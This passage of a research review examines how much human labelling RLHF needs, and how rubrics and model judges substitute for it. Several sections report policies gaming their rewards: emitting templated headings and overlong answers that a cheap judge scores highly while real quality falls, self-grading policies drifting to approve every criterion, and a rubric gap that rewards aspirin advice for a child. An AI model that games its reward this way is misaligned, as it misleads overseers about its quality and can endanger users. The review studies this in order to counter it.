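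The table assumes that every comparison is relevant to every prompt (p = 1) and that K is large enough not to matter. The last column shows the gain, if every label is correct, from a design in the paper's proof that compares every pair among about √(2M) responses and picks the best.

| Comparisons | Ceiling on the gain | Gain from comparing every pair |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4.1σ | 2.3σ |
| 20,000 | 4.6σ | 2.7σ |
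| 200,000 | 5.1σ | 3.1σ |
| 2 million | 5.5σ | 3.4σ |

Going from 20,000 to 200,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by only about 10% but raises the human time tenfold, to about 363,000 hours at GDPval's average of 109 minutes per comparison. Raising the ceiling to 6σ would take about 33 million comparisons.

So the number of labels needed grows very quickly if a developer insists on further gains from the same starting policy, but a developer who accepts slightly smaller gains can do without most of them. Aouad and colleagues also use the formula to recommend training to a KL divergence of about log(pM), because stopping earlier wastes information in the labels and going further risks over-optimisation.

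### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on M using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They took 1,000 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations and generated 600 responses to each with a 4-billion-parameter language model. They paired the responses, making 300 comparisons per prompt and 300,000 in all, and used the large reward model to choose the better response in each pair. They then trained small reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of the comparisons.

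They tested each small reward model by having it pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average quality it reached at any number of responses. They then fitted curves to the results for ten of the smallest reward models. A curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M.

A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the test barely distinguishes it from the predicted curve. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, log M fitted the smallest reward models slightly better. For the larger reward models with noiseless labels, √log M fitted better by a small but statistically significant margin.

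The choice between these two curves makes little practical difference, because under both, each extra unit of quality takes many times more labels. Suppose both are fitted so that they agree at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons. Under √log M, going from 300,000 to 300 million comparisons would then add 85% as much quality as going from 600 to 300,000 did. Under log M, it would add 111% as much.

The experiment is stronger evidence for the shape of the curve than for the theory's explanation of it. In the theory, comparisons give no information about responses outside the data, but every test response in the experiment was new, and the reward models could only score it by generalising from other prompts. The number of prompts also rose with the number of comparisons, from 2 to 1,000, so the curve may partly reflect the benefit of more varied prompts. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues,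 2024) found that adding different prompts improved a reward model more than adding different responses to the same prompts.

The theory also assumes that someone chooses all the pairs in advance. This matters even in the simple model with p = 1. A knockout tournament, in which winners meet winners, can find the best of 20,001 responses with 20,000 correct comparisons. That response would be about 4.0σ above average, compared with 2.7σ for the best of the 200 responses a developer can rank by comparing every pair.

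A bigger limitation is that the experiment never trained a policy. It only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed one. A trained policy can write responses that the starting policy almost never would, and people can then compare those responses. The theorem doesn't cover this case, which Aouad and colleagues leave to future work, along with tests on human preferences.

### Choosing what to ask people

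A developer can collect labels during training and choose which responses people see. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports that this cut the number of labels needed by about 90%. The Google DeepMind researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts about writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects. For their baseline, offline RLHF, they collected all the comparisons on the starting policy's responses, then trained a reward model and optimised the policy.

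The online method instead updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. The policy generated 16 responses to each prompt. To choose which two to compare, the researchers attached 100 small networks to the reward model, each making its own prediction. They picked the pair for which the predictions varied most, because a judgement on that pair was likely to give the reward model new information.

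One of their examples asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The predictions varied least for the answers "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and comparing those would teach the reward model almost nothing about how to read the comment. The predictions varied most for "positive" and "Neutral.", which classify the comment differently.

Earlier online methods tended to collapse after some number of batches. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal. A constant normally cancels out of the average policy gradient, but only if the responses are a random sample from the policy. Their method trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses, which may be why the constant had an effect.

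With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the full method matched offline RLHF with 200,000. This can be reconciled with the results of Aouad and colleagues. When ten times as many labels raise quality by only about 10%, a method that achieves 10% higher quality than a standard method with the same labels can match it using a tenth of them.

The same flatness explains the paper's prediction of a thousandfold gain at a million comparisons. The researchers fitted a curve to each method's results and extended both curves. On the extended curves, a million comparisons with the online method match a billion with offline RLHF. The experiments had only 200,000 training prompts with one comparison each, so the offline curve extends to 5,000 times as many comparisons as the data covers. A small error in its slope would greatly change the predicted gain.

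A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, rather than people, supplied every label in this experiment and also judged the final results. It had itself been trained on human feedback. Its choices were sampled with probabilities from the Bradley–Terry formula, exactly as the reward model in training assumed. People get tired, disagree and have biases that more comparisons don't remove. The experiment therefore shows that a model trained with online collection can learn a consistent judge's preferences from far fewer labels, but the saving with real labellers could be smaller.

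The method would also be slow with expert judges. Collecting 20,000 comparisons in batches of 64 takes about 312 rounds. If each comparison took 109 minutes, the comparisons would add about 24 days to the run, even with 64 experts available around the clock. Larger batches would shorten the wait, but the choice of pairs would then rely on an older reward model.

### When exploration wastes labels

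Methods that favour uncertain answers can also waste labels. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example with one good answer and two bad ones. An existing method favours answers whose quality relative to a reference answer is uncertain, and people compare two answers drawn from the resulting policy. If the reference is the good answer and the method hasn't sampled it yet, both bad answers look uncertain. People then keep comparing the bad answers with each other, which never shows how either compares with the good one.

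Li and Yan prove that, with at least 16% probability, this method stays far from the best policy for a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with r_max/β, the largest possible reward divided by the KL coefficient. If that ratio is 10, the bound is about 11,000 comparisons. Their own method compares an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy. They prove that its average shortfall shrinks towards zero without this exponential delay, but only for a simplified problem with a fixed list of answers and no prompts.

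In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) address a related problem, in which a policy stops producing a kind of response after a few unlucky comparisons. They represent each pair of responses as a list of numbers taken from the language model, and track which kinds of difference past comparisons have covered. Training then gives a bonus to responses that differ in poorly covered ways. They report that this method used labels more efficiently than earlier ones.

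Selecting examples doesn't always help. Ye and Benton tried choosing the responses on which the reward model's grades varied most, or on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither choice produced better grading instructions than a random sample. Those instructions drew on only 5 to 10 graded responses at a time, and two sets of instructions written from the same responses differed more than the selection methods did. Asghari and colleagues used thousands of selected comparisons to update the reward model itself, so the two results don't contradict each other.

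### Training on an expert's comments

Ye and Benton also used their experiments with short stories and research plans to measure how much of an expert's time a developer could save. Qwen3-8B wrote stories of about 1,000 words on a suggested topic. Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for research on AI alignment and planned the best first experiment that one researcher could finish in about a week. In each experiment, the reward model began as a copy of the policy, with instructions for grading. Stronger Claude models, Opus 4.1 for the stories and Opus 4.5 for the plans, stood in for the human expert. They critiqued each response in detail, then scored it out of 100.

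The researchers first trained each policy directly on the expert's grades. This took on the order of 100,000 grades and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for experiment plans. They treated these gains as the most that training could achieve, and measured every method that needed fewer grades by the share of the gain it recovered.

The methods that need less expert time repeat a cycle. The policy trains against the reward model for a while, the expert grades a sample of its latest responses, the researchers update the reward model, and training continues. In the versions that changed only the reward model's instructions, the expert also graded about 100 responses at regular checkpoints, and the researchers updated the instructions once quality had clearly fallen. The researchers found over-optimised policies hard to repair, so the checks were worth the expert's time,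 but checking and choosing between instructions used most of the expert grades.

| How the reward model learned | Stories: gain recovered | Experiment plans: gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions only | 8% | 39% |
| Instructions updated from expert feedback | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer grades | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer grades |
| Fine-tuned on fewer expert critiques | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer grades | 100%, with 10 times fewer grades |
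| Fine-tuned on more expert critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer grades | 100% |

New instructions helped with stories, but most of the improvement came from the first update. The new instructions did no better than the original ones with experiment plans. Fine-tuning the reward model worked much better, but it needed a large first batch of grades. In the story experiment, fine-tuning on only a few critiques made the reward model agree with the expert less than before.

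The critiques were essential. In the story experiment, the researchers also trained a reward model on the expert's scores alone, with as many grades as the version in the table that took the most human time. The policy began to over-optimise within 200 steps of every update. Each update restored the reward model's agreement with the expert on the current stories, but the agreement soon fell again. A reward model trained on the critiques alone did about as well as one trained on both critiques and scores. A score of 62 doesn't show whether the problem was the dialogue or the ending, so a reward model trained only on scores can attribute the low score to the wrong one, and the policy can exploit that error.

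The savings in human time would be smaller than the savings in grades, because a person needs longer to write a detailed critique than to pick the better of two stories. If writing the critique tripled the time per story, using 20 times fewer responses would cut human time by a factor of about 7. The savings are also measured against having an expert grade every response in training, which standard RLHF already avoids. The main benefit over an ordinary reward model trained on scores was that training could continue for longer before quality fell.

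Using a language model as the expert probably made the task easier. The reward model learned to imitate another language model's written reasoning, which follows a regular format and doesn't get shorter from fatigue. Human critiques may leave out considerations that the expert takes for granted. Ye and Benton acknowledge that their set-up is simpler than learning from real experts. They studied two tasks and ran each method only once or twice. Still, the gap between scores and critiques was large, which suggests that an expert who has already spent an hour reading a response should spend a few more minutes writing down why it is good or bad.

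### Many quick labels or a few careful ones

People can spend the same number of hours making many quick judgements or a few careful ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this choice on tasks with two possible answers, such as judging whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. They priced a correct label at $1 and a weak label, supplied by a small language model, at 10 cents. They trained Llama-3 8B, a larger model, first on weak labels and then on correct ones.

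The best mixture of weak and correct labels depended on the budget. Up to $64, buying only weak labels worked best, because the few correct labels the budget could buy taught the model very little. At $256 to $512, a mixture worked best. In one set of tests with a budget of $257, the best mixture had about nine weak labels in every ten. From about $1,000, buying only correct labels worked best, because the budget covered enough of them to finish the training. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy by up to 5 percentage points at the same cost.

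These thresholds don't carry over directly to RLHF. The model was learning to classify fixed examples, and no policy was being trained to exploit its mistakes. An error that affects one example in a hundred lowers a classifier's accuracy by one percentage point, whereas a policy can learn to trigger that error all the time. The mistakes of hurried human judges, such as favouring long and confident answers, also differ from those of small language models. But the middle of the range matches the situation of many developers, who can buy plenty of quick judgements and far too few careful ones.

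One proposal takes this idea to an extreme by combining hundreds of thousands of quick labels with 1,000 very careful ones. If 100 skilled people each spent five working days per label, they would finish the careful labels in 50 working days. That is 40,000 hours of work, the same as 20,000 two-hour judgements. One part of the reward model would learn to predict the quick labels, and another would learn the difference between a quick label and a careful one. For example, if a quick reviewer gives a code change 70 points and a reviewer who spends a week on it gives it 45, the second part learns a correction of −25.

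Aouad and colleagues' formula gives this proposal some support. With p = 1, cutting the number of comparisons from 20,000 to 1,000 lowers the ceiling by 15%, from 4.6σ to 3.9σ. Label noise doesn't change the ceiling, but it does affect how close a policy can get to it. If careful judgements are much more accurate, they could easily make up for the lower ceiling.

The proposal is most likely to work when quick reviewers keep making the same kinds of mistake. If they miss the same type of security hole in one code change in 20, 1,000 careful labels will include about 50 examples of it. A flaw that occurs in one change in 1,000 will appear once on average, with a 37% chance that it doesn't appear at all. Careful reviewers should therefore concentrate on responses that seem likely to contain rare flaws, which requires some way of finding those responses first.

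For tasks with very long inputs, a similar plan would train mainly on short inputs and add a few thousand careful labels on long ones. A $2 million budget for 1,000 labels allows $2,000 per label, enough for roughly ten hours of an experienced software engineer's time. Both plans rely on educated guesses rather than experiments for how many labels would be enough.

### Whether larger models need fewer labels

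If larger models learn from fewer human judgements, the number needed could fall even as each one takes longer. There is good reason to expect larger models to need fewer. A large language model has already learned many distinctions from its training text, such as the difference between a valid proof and one that only sounds valid, so a small set of labels may be enough to show which distinctions people care about.

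Mallen and Belrose found some evidence for this on a test of general knowledge. Training on 256 or 1,024 correct labels didn't reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's knowledge, but it brought out most of the 70-billion-parameter version's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with about ten examples. The researchers call this weak evidence, partly because OpenAI's earlier training of GPT-4o-mini could have made the task easier. Mallen and Belrose also trained it through OpenAI's service, which differed from their set-up for Llama.

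The results with Claude Haiku 4.5 suggest the same. Its original grading instructions recovered 39% of the possible gain, compared with 8% for Qwen3-8B, and a reward model fine-tuned on relatively few critiques recovered all of the gain. But the two models did different tasks, so the difference may not be due to their capabilities. Haiku's over-optimisation was also more sudden and more severe than Qwen's.

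Hou and colleagues trained policies with 9, 32 and about 200 billion parameters, tested them mainly on reasoning, and found that larger policies gained less from RLHF when the reward model stayed the same size. This may be partly because larger policies start out better and have less room to improve. The result is also consistent with a reward model that can't detect the differences that still matter in a stronger policy's work. The study didn't measure how many labels each policy needed. A developer would also normally enlarge the reward model along with the policy, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments a larger reward model allowed more optimisation.

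The differences between outputs also get smaller as policies improve, so it takes more human judgements to detect them. A larger reward model could offset this by generalising better, but only if people can still see the differences reliably.

The two sides may be right about different stages of progress. So far, RLHF has mostly brought out abilities that a model had already acquired from text written by people, and larger models have more of these abilities. Developers who want work better than anything in that text will have to train for longer, on responses unlike any that people have judged before. The number of labels needed could therefore keep falling as models grow, then rise once there are no human examples good enough to learn from.

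## Written criteria and model judges in place of people

A written criterion applies to every response to a prompt, including those the policy has not yet written, while a preference comparison covers only two. A model judge can apply the criterion in seconds. A few hours spent writing criteria can therefore supply the reward for a million responses, if the criteria describe good work and the judge applies them correctly.

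### Sixteen principles

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the best-known early version of this idea in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers without paying people to label them, so they wrote 16 short principles, many of them slightly different wordings of a request for the less harmful response.

Their method has two stages. In the first, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against one of the principles and rewrites it, and the researchers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. In the second, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each prompt, and a model judge picks the one that better fits a principle. Ordinary RLHF follows, using the judge's choices in place of people's.

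The judge made about 183,000 comparisons, which would have taken people about 6,100 hours at two minutes each. But people still supplied roughly 135,000 comparisons of how helpful responses were, so the principles replaced only the human labels for harm.

The researchers also tried having the judge reason in writing before it chose. This improved its choices but made its probabilities overconfident, close to 0 or 100%. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 60% corresponds to a gap of 0.4 between two scores, so no single comparison could push the reward model towards a larger gap. Policies trained for too long still developed habits that no principle required, such as adding the same reassurance to many answers.

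Sixteen principles can cover harm in general, but a judge can't use them to determine which test a doctor should order for a particular patient. That requires separate criteria for each prompt.

### From a checklist to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained policies on medical and scientific questions with a separate rubric for each prompt. They work at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. The method has four steps:

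1. A language model writes the rubric. It works from a reference answer, which stands in for an expert's guidance.
2. It marks each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and each of these labels carries a weight.
3. The policy writes a group of responses to the prompt, and a model judge checks each one against the rubric.
4. The judge's findings become one number per response, which GRPO turns into advantages.

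The researchers tried two versions of the last step. In the explicit version, the judge answers yes or no for each criterion, and a program calculates the weighted share that the response meets:

reward = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating, weighing the criteria as it sees fit.

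The baseline was a judge that rated each response on a numerical scale without a rubric. Scale AI reports that on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, the policy trained with this baseline scored 0.249, while the best rubric policy, which used the implicit version, scored 0.319, or 28% higher. Rubric rewards also did at least as well as rewards from comparing responses with an expert's reference answer, and they helped smaller judges match human preferences.

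HealthBench scores answers with rubrics, so the test may favour a policy trained on rubrics. But physicians wrote the benchmark's criteria, and the policy did not train on them. The experiment also supports spending some expert time on the rubrics, because those written with expert guidance were more accurate and produced significantly better policies than those a model wrote alone.

### A rubric with a hole in it

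Suppose a parent asks how to look after a six-year-old with chickenpox, and a doctor writes five criteria. The policy gives two responses.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the signs that need urgent care | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests ways to relieve the itching | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how long the child is infectious | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Warns about contact with pregnant women | 1 | No | Yes |
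| Uses plain language | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Response B also recommends aspirin for the fever. In children with chickenpox, aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness. No criterion mentions aspirin, so the dangerous response gets the higher reward. If these two responses were the whole group, GRPO would give Response B an advantage of +1 and the other response −1, which would push the policy towards recommending aspirin.

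The doctor can fix the rubric in a minute by adding "Does not suggest aspirin" with a weight of 5. Response A then scores 14/15, or 0.93, and Response B scores 10/15, or 0.67. But somebody has to think of aspirin in advance or notice it in a response, and a doctor can't list every kind of dangerous advice.

The judge made no mistakes, so a better one wouldn't have helped. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) also distinguish judges that wrongly credit a response with meeting a criterion from rubrics that leave something out. They assessed trained policies with a panel of three leading models. Even strong judges using the rubrics sometimes favoured responses that judges without rubrics rated worse overall.

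### One question at a time

Breaking a task into small questions can make a judge much more reliable. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Cohere tested this on instructions that a program can check, so they could measure the judges' mistakes exactly. For example, an instruction might ask for three bullet points that mention Paris and don't use the word "travel". A response that meets two of the three requirements gets a soft reward of 2/3, whereas a pass-or-fail judge would give it 0.

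The judges were OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. When the smaller model judged whether a whole response was correct, it accepted only 48% of correct responses and 34% of incorrect ones. When it judged one requirement at a time, it marked as met 87% of the requirements that were met and 28% of those that weren't.

On these figures, a checklist gives a clearer reward than a single verdict. Under the checklist, the average rewards of a correct response and one that fails a single requirement out of five differ by (0.87 − 0.28)/5, or about 0.12. With a single yes-or-no verdict, the average rewards of correct and incorrect responses differ by slightly more, 0.14. But a single verdict has a standard deviation of about 0.5, while the average of five independent verdicts has one of about 0.15. The difference is therefore about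 0.8 standard deviations with the checklist and only 0.3 with the single verdict. The checklist's benefit is smaller if the judge tends to make the same mistake on all five requirements.

Partial credit also distorts the reward. A contract with nine correct clauses and the tenth missing may be worthless, yet it earns 0.9. Dash and colleagues show mathematically that a checklist is guaranteed to help only if it reduces noise by enough to outweigh this distortion.

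They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy whose score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, was 73.9% at the start. After 200 steps, its score depended on both the judge and the source of the checklist:

| Source of the checklist | 20B judge | 120B judge |
|---|---|---|
| The untrained policy | 75.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek R1, a stronger model | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| The true requirements | 85.9% | 86.6% |

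Training with a program that checked the true requirements gave 87.2%. Switching from the smaller to the larger judge gained 1.6 points when both used R1's checklists, while giving the smaller judge the true requirements instead of the checklists gained 3.5. A developer with little money may therefore gain more from improving the criteria than from using a judge six times the size. However, the true requirements were known exactly in this experiment, and on a hard-to-verify task someone would have to work them out.

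### Policies that grade themselves

A developer can save the cost of a separate judge by having the policy grade its own responses. When Dash and colleagues used a fixed copy of the original policy as the judge, training produced no improvement, and the score was 73.8% after 200 steps. The score fell to 55.1% by step 400 when they let the judge change along with the policy.

A policy with a fixed judge can raise its reward only by writing responses that the judge prefers. If the same network writes and judges, it can also raise its reward by judging more leniently. Training reinforces both, so the network drifts towards answering yes to every criterion.

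To prevent this, the researchers trained the judge on examples whose correct verdicts they knew, and on recent responses where its repeated verdicts mostly agreed. They also penalised it for yes verdicts on responses that had failed overall. With eight verdicts per criterion, the score rose to 77.0% after 100 steps, a modest gain compared with those from longer runs with separate judges. The known verdicts amount to a small set of human-certified examples, and on hard-to-verify tasks people would have to supply them.

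A policy that writes its own rubrics runs a similar risk. 机器之心's *NeurIPS 2026｜小红书 × 复旦大学用DR-Rubric为开放式强化学习构建评分标准* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology press, describes a method from the company Xiaohongshu and Fudan University that has a model research a question before it writes the criteria. For example, when asked how much sugar people should eat per day, the model looks up the official advice and the different definitions of sugar intake, then turns them into points to check.

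The researchers later had the trained policy take over writing the rubrics. Over three rounds, its average score on six benchmarks went from 60.8 to 60.2 and then to 61.2. With further rounds, the reward could keep rising while real performance collapsed.

### What developers disclose

Several developers have described rewards of this kind. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its V3.2 model describes a reward model for general tasks that uses a separate rubric for each prompt and writes out its judgement. The 2025 report on Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes a model that judges its own responses by comparing them in pairs against rubrics, some written by people. Moonshot keeps updating the judge on tasks with checkable answers, and concedes that its rubrics may favour confident answers even when the question is ambiguous.

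Meta's *Rubric-Based Benchmarking and Reinforcement Learning for Advancing LLM Instruction Following* (2025) presents a test and a training method. The test has over 1,600 prompts with rubrics curated by experts. For *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, also from Meta, researchers extracted research goals and matching rubrics from published scientific papers, then had a model practise writing research plans and grade them itself. Xiaohongshu already uses its research-based rubrics in its business, according to 机器之心.

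These reports show that rubric rewards have moved beyond small experiments. The reports are weaker evidence of how well the rewards work, because each developer chose its own tests, and a model judge often grades those tests too.

### How close judges come to people

RAND, a research organisation, measured how accurately model judges use rubrics to grade open-ended answers. The judges' average errors ranged from 9 to 25 percentage points. The best judge did about as well as a small pilot group of non-experts, and sometimes better, while using several orders of magnitude less time and money.

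That makes model judges a good replacement for hurried non-experts. An error of 9 points would still obscure the differences between good responses late in training, unless most of the error is the same for every response to a prompt and so cancels when the advantage is computed.

A model judge can be worse than a program at selecting training tasks, even when it has the right answers. In an experiment with coding assistants, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026, *Aligning Autoresearch*) used a program to check that each practice task was hard for the policy but possible for a stronger model. Training on these tasks raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on competition problems from 36.8% to 42.8%. They then had a model judge select the tasks instead, by comparing solutions with the known answer. A program still gave the reward in training, but the trained model scored only 28.0%, below its original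 36.8%.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI measured what happens when a policy trains against a judge for a long time, which accuracy on a fixed set of answers can't show. GPT-4o-mini, the cheaper of two judges, supplied the training reward. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's responses to a separate set of questions, and its grades served as the gold reward. The stronger judge costs at least 20 times as much per token, so the researchers couldn't afford to use it for every response in training.

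In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained on medical rubrics and tested on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations. Two model judges, one cheap and one stronger, scored the results. Both judges' scores rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72%. In the science version of the experiment, the stronger judge's score fell more than 20 points from its peak.

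Late in training, the policy had learned a template. Its responses were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and on the science questions every response ran until it hit the length limit. Criteria such as "well organised" appear in the rubrics for many prompts, so a layout that satisfies the weaker judge on one prompt earns reward on almost all of them. The weaker judge's mistakes were also nearly all in the policy's favour. It credited many criteria that the stronger judge rejected but rejected at most 3.1% that the stronger judge accepted.

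Both judges are language models, so the experiment doesn't measure what people would have thought of the answers. Yang and colleagues point out that if the stronger judge were just too strict, its scores would be lower throughout rather than rising and then falling. Its errors could still have changed as the policy's style changed. The templates and overlong answers make it more likely that the answers really got worse, since a reader can see these problems without relying on either judge.

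### Leaving out criteria at random

Yang and colleagues address this by leaving out a different random part of the rubric at each training step. With a dropout fraction of 50%, about half of the criteria count towards the reward. Within a step, all responses to a prompt are scored on the same criteria, because GRPO compares those scores with one another. The judge already checks the whole rubric in one pass, so the method needs no extra judging.

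Let δₖ be how far a response is above its group's average on criterion k, and let f be the chance of leaving a criterion out. Before GRPO scales it, the response's advantage is the sum of wₖδₖ over the criteria that remain. Across many random selections, this has

average = (1 − f) · Σ wₖδₖ and variance = f(1 − f) · Σ wₖ²δₖ².

With the full rubric, a response that is ahead by 1 on a single criterion with a weight of 4 has an advantage of 4, and so does a response that is ahead by 1 on four criteria with a weight of 1 each. If f is 0.5, both average 2, but the first gets either 4 or 0, while the second gets between 1 and 3 seven times out of eight. The reward for a trick that satisfies one heavily weighted criterion therefore varies more than the reward for broad improvement.

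But the average doesn't favour the second response, so the incentive to use the trick remains. Yang and colleagues think the added noise slows the learning of such tricks, but they present this only as an intuition.

The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria left out | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
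|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In the science experiment, a policy trained with 50% dropout lost 16.4 points after its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Leaving out 60% of the medical criteria made the score late in training slightly worse than using all of them, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

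Training without dropout and stopping at the peak would have produced a better policy than training with dropout to the end. In science, the policy without dropout would have scored 67.5%, compared with about 53% with dropout. In medicine the difference was smaller, 31.2% compared with a late average of about 30%. In these experiments, using a stronger judge to decide when to stop would have helped more than changing the reward.

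Dropout is less effective when several criteria are nearly the same. If three criteria all require clear structure, and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out in only one step out of eight. The researchers therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and leaving out whole groups, which further improved the late scores for every model size.

The opposite approach is to put more weight on the criteria that currently separate the policy's responses. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* because a policy learns nothing from the many criteria it always meets or from those it can't yet meet, which may include the ones people consider most important. In Yang and colleagues' medical test, this method had the lowest late score, at 27.0%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the criteria on which responses differ most may be the ones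 the policy is learning to exploit. They tested the method only on unfamiliar questions and with its standard settings, so it may still work well on prompts like those in training.

### Judges that prefer the model's version

Model judges can also assess quality poorly before any training starts. Meta researchers described a test of this in *Towards RL for Superhuman Text*, a September 2026 post on their research blog, and Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) covers the test in detail. The researchers removed a section, such as the introduction or the conclusion, from published computer science papers and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. A model judge then compared the replacement with the expert's original in both orders.

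Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as writer and as judge. Depending on the combination, the judge preferred the AI-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. When GPT-5.6 first wrote a rubric for the task, the AI-written section got the higher score every time. The rubrics tended to reward breadth and fluency and to penalize experts for deliberate omissions. A policy trained on such a reward would learn to write more slop, meaning fluent text with little substance.

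These figures show that the judges disagree with the experts who wrote the papers, but they don't prove the judges wrong, because a published introduction can be bad and a model might improve it. The perfect score for AI text under a rubric is hard to explain that way, since it would mean that no expert wrote the better section.

Meta's remedy is reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics. The researchers collect passages by experts, have a model write its own version of each, and revise the instructions for writing rubrics until the experts' passages score higher than the model's. They train a policy against the new rubrics, look for weaknesses in its writing, and repeat the process. In a trial with 52 sections from 13 papers, on the papers held back for testing, experts' sections at first scored 4.2 points lower than the model's. After seven revisions, they scored 2.76 points higher.

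The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B on 2,243 sections from 561 papers. It scored 9.60 on the least favourable of three learned rubrics, where the human originals score 10. Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced that they had "solved the AI slop problem (!)".

Only 38 human judgements support that claim. In 18 of them, the researchers compared sections written for their own papers, without knowing which model had written which, and preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times. In the other 20, readers of short stories preferred the trained model 19 times. Given 16 preferences out of 18, the true rate probably lies between about 67% and 97%, so the training very likely improved the writing.

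The more serious weakness is that people compared the trained model with its own untrained version, not with the experts. The claim that it writes nearly as well as an expert therefore rests on Meta's rubrics and a model judge. On Wikipedia articles, the trained model scored only 4.0 out of 10 even on those rubrics, up from 2.7, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9. Li and colleagues include the method in Meta's longer technical report, published at the end of October 2026.

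The method also treats experts' writing as the standard to reach. A rubric that must always rank the expert's section first will mark down a section that improves on it in an unfamiliar way.

### Where the human hours go

Suppose experts spend two hours writing each of 1,000 rubrics, or 2,000 hours in total. If a developer then scores a million responses with the rubrics, that works out to about seven seconds of human time per response, whereas an expert in GDPval took 109 minutes to grade one task. Rubrics also last longer than preference comparisons in one respect, because they don't depend on which policy wrote the responses.

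Auditing the judge also takes human time. In the science experiment, Yang and colleagues' stronger judge graded 368 responses every 20 steps, or about 11,000 over 600 steps. At ten minutes per response, people would have needed about 1,840 hours to do this, nearly as long as writing the rubrics took. A developer can check fewer responses, but will then notice only large declines. Suppose experts' scores for different responses have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 100 new responses at each check, the difference between two checks has a standard error of 2.8 points. Checks this precise would detect the collapse on science questions but not the 3-point decline on medical ones.

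Rubrics also need to be updated. A criterion no longer affects the advantages once nearly every response meets it, and experts then have to work out what still separates better responses from worse ones. Zhang and colleagues had a model do this by comparing pairs of excellent responses. Ye and Benton's revised grading instructions helped with stories but not with experiment plans. Someone who knows the subject has to read the policy's current responses to find gaps like the one about aspirin.

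The amount of detail experts provide probably matters. Li and colleagues had an AI agent build a test of whether models can tell if a paper's authors have answered a reviewer's objection. When a person described the goal in one sentence, Claude Opus 5 scored 83.1 on the finished test. When a person wrote a detailed specification and chose the source material, it scored 65.9, and the harder test still passed its quality checks. These are single runs, and building a test differs from writing a rubric, but both jobs involve deciding what good work looks like. Mehta, Panavas and Chen (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, also argue for rubrics curated by experts, although their employer, Surge AI, sells data of this kind.

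Some of the necessary human work may already have been done. The 561 papers in Meta's experiment took years to produce, and the researchers could use them as examples of good writing without paying for new ones. Published papers, court judgments and well-maintained software could serve the same purpose in other fields. If no expert has yet done a task well, a developer must pay people to produce or check the first good examples.

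## Assisted judges and learning from tasks that can be checked

An AI assistant can help an expert judge responses in less time, for example by finding the parts that need checking. A developer can also train a judge on tasks with known answers and then use it on tasks without known answers. Both methods have done well in experiments, but mostly on tasks where the researchers already had trustworthy answers.

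### What the person still has to do

An assistant can save a person time by writing a critique, which lists possible flaws in a response, because confirming a bug is quicker than finding it. The person checks each item and decides how much the real flaws matter. If the list has six items and each takes five minutes, checking them takes half an hour. But the person still has to find any flaws the list leaves out.

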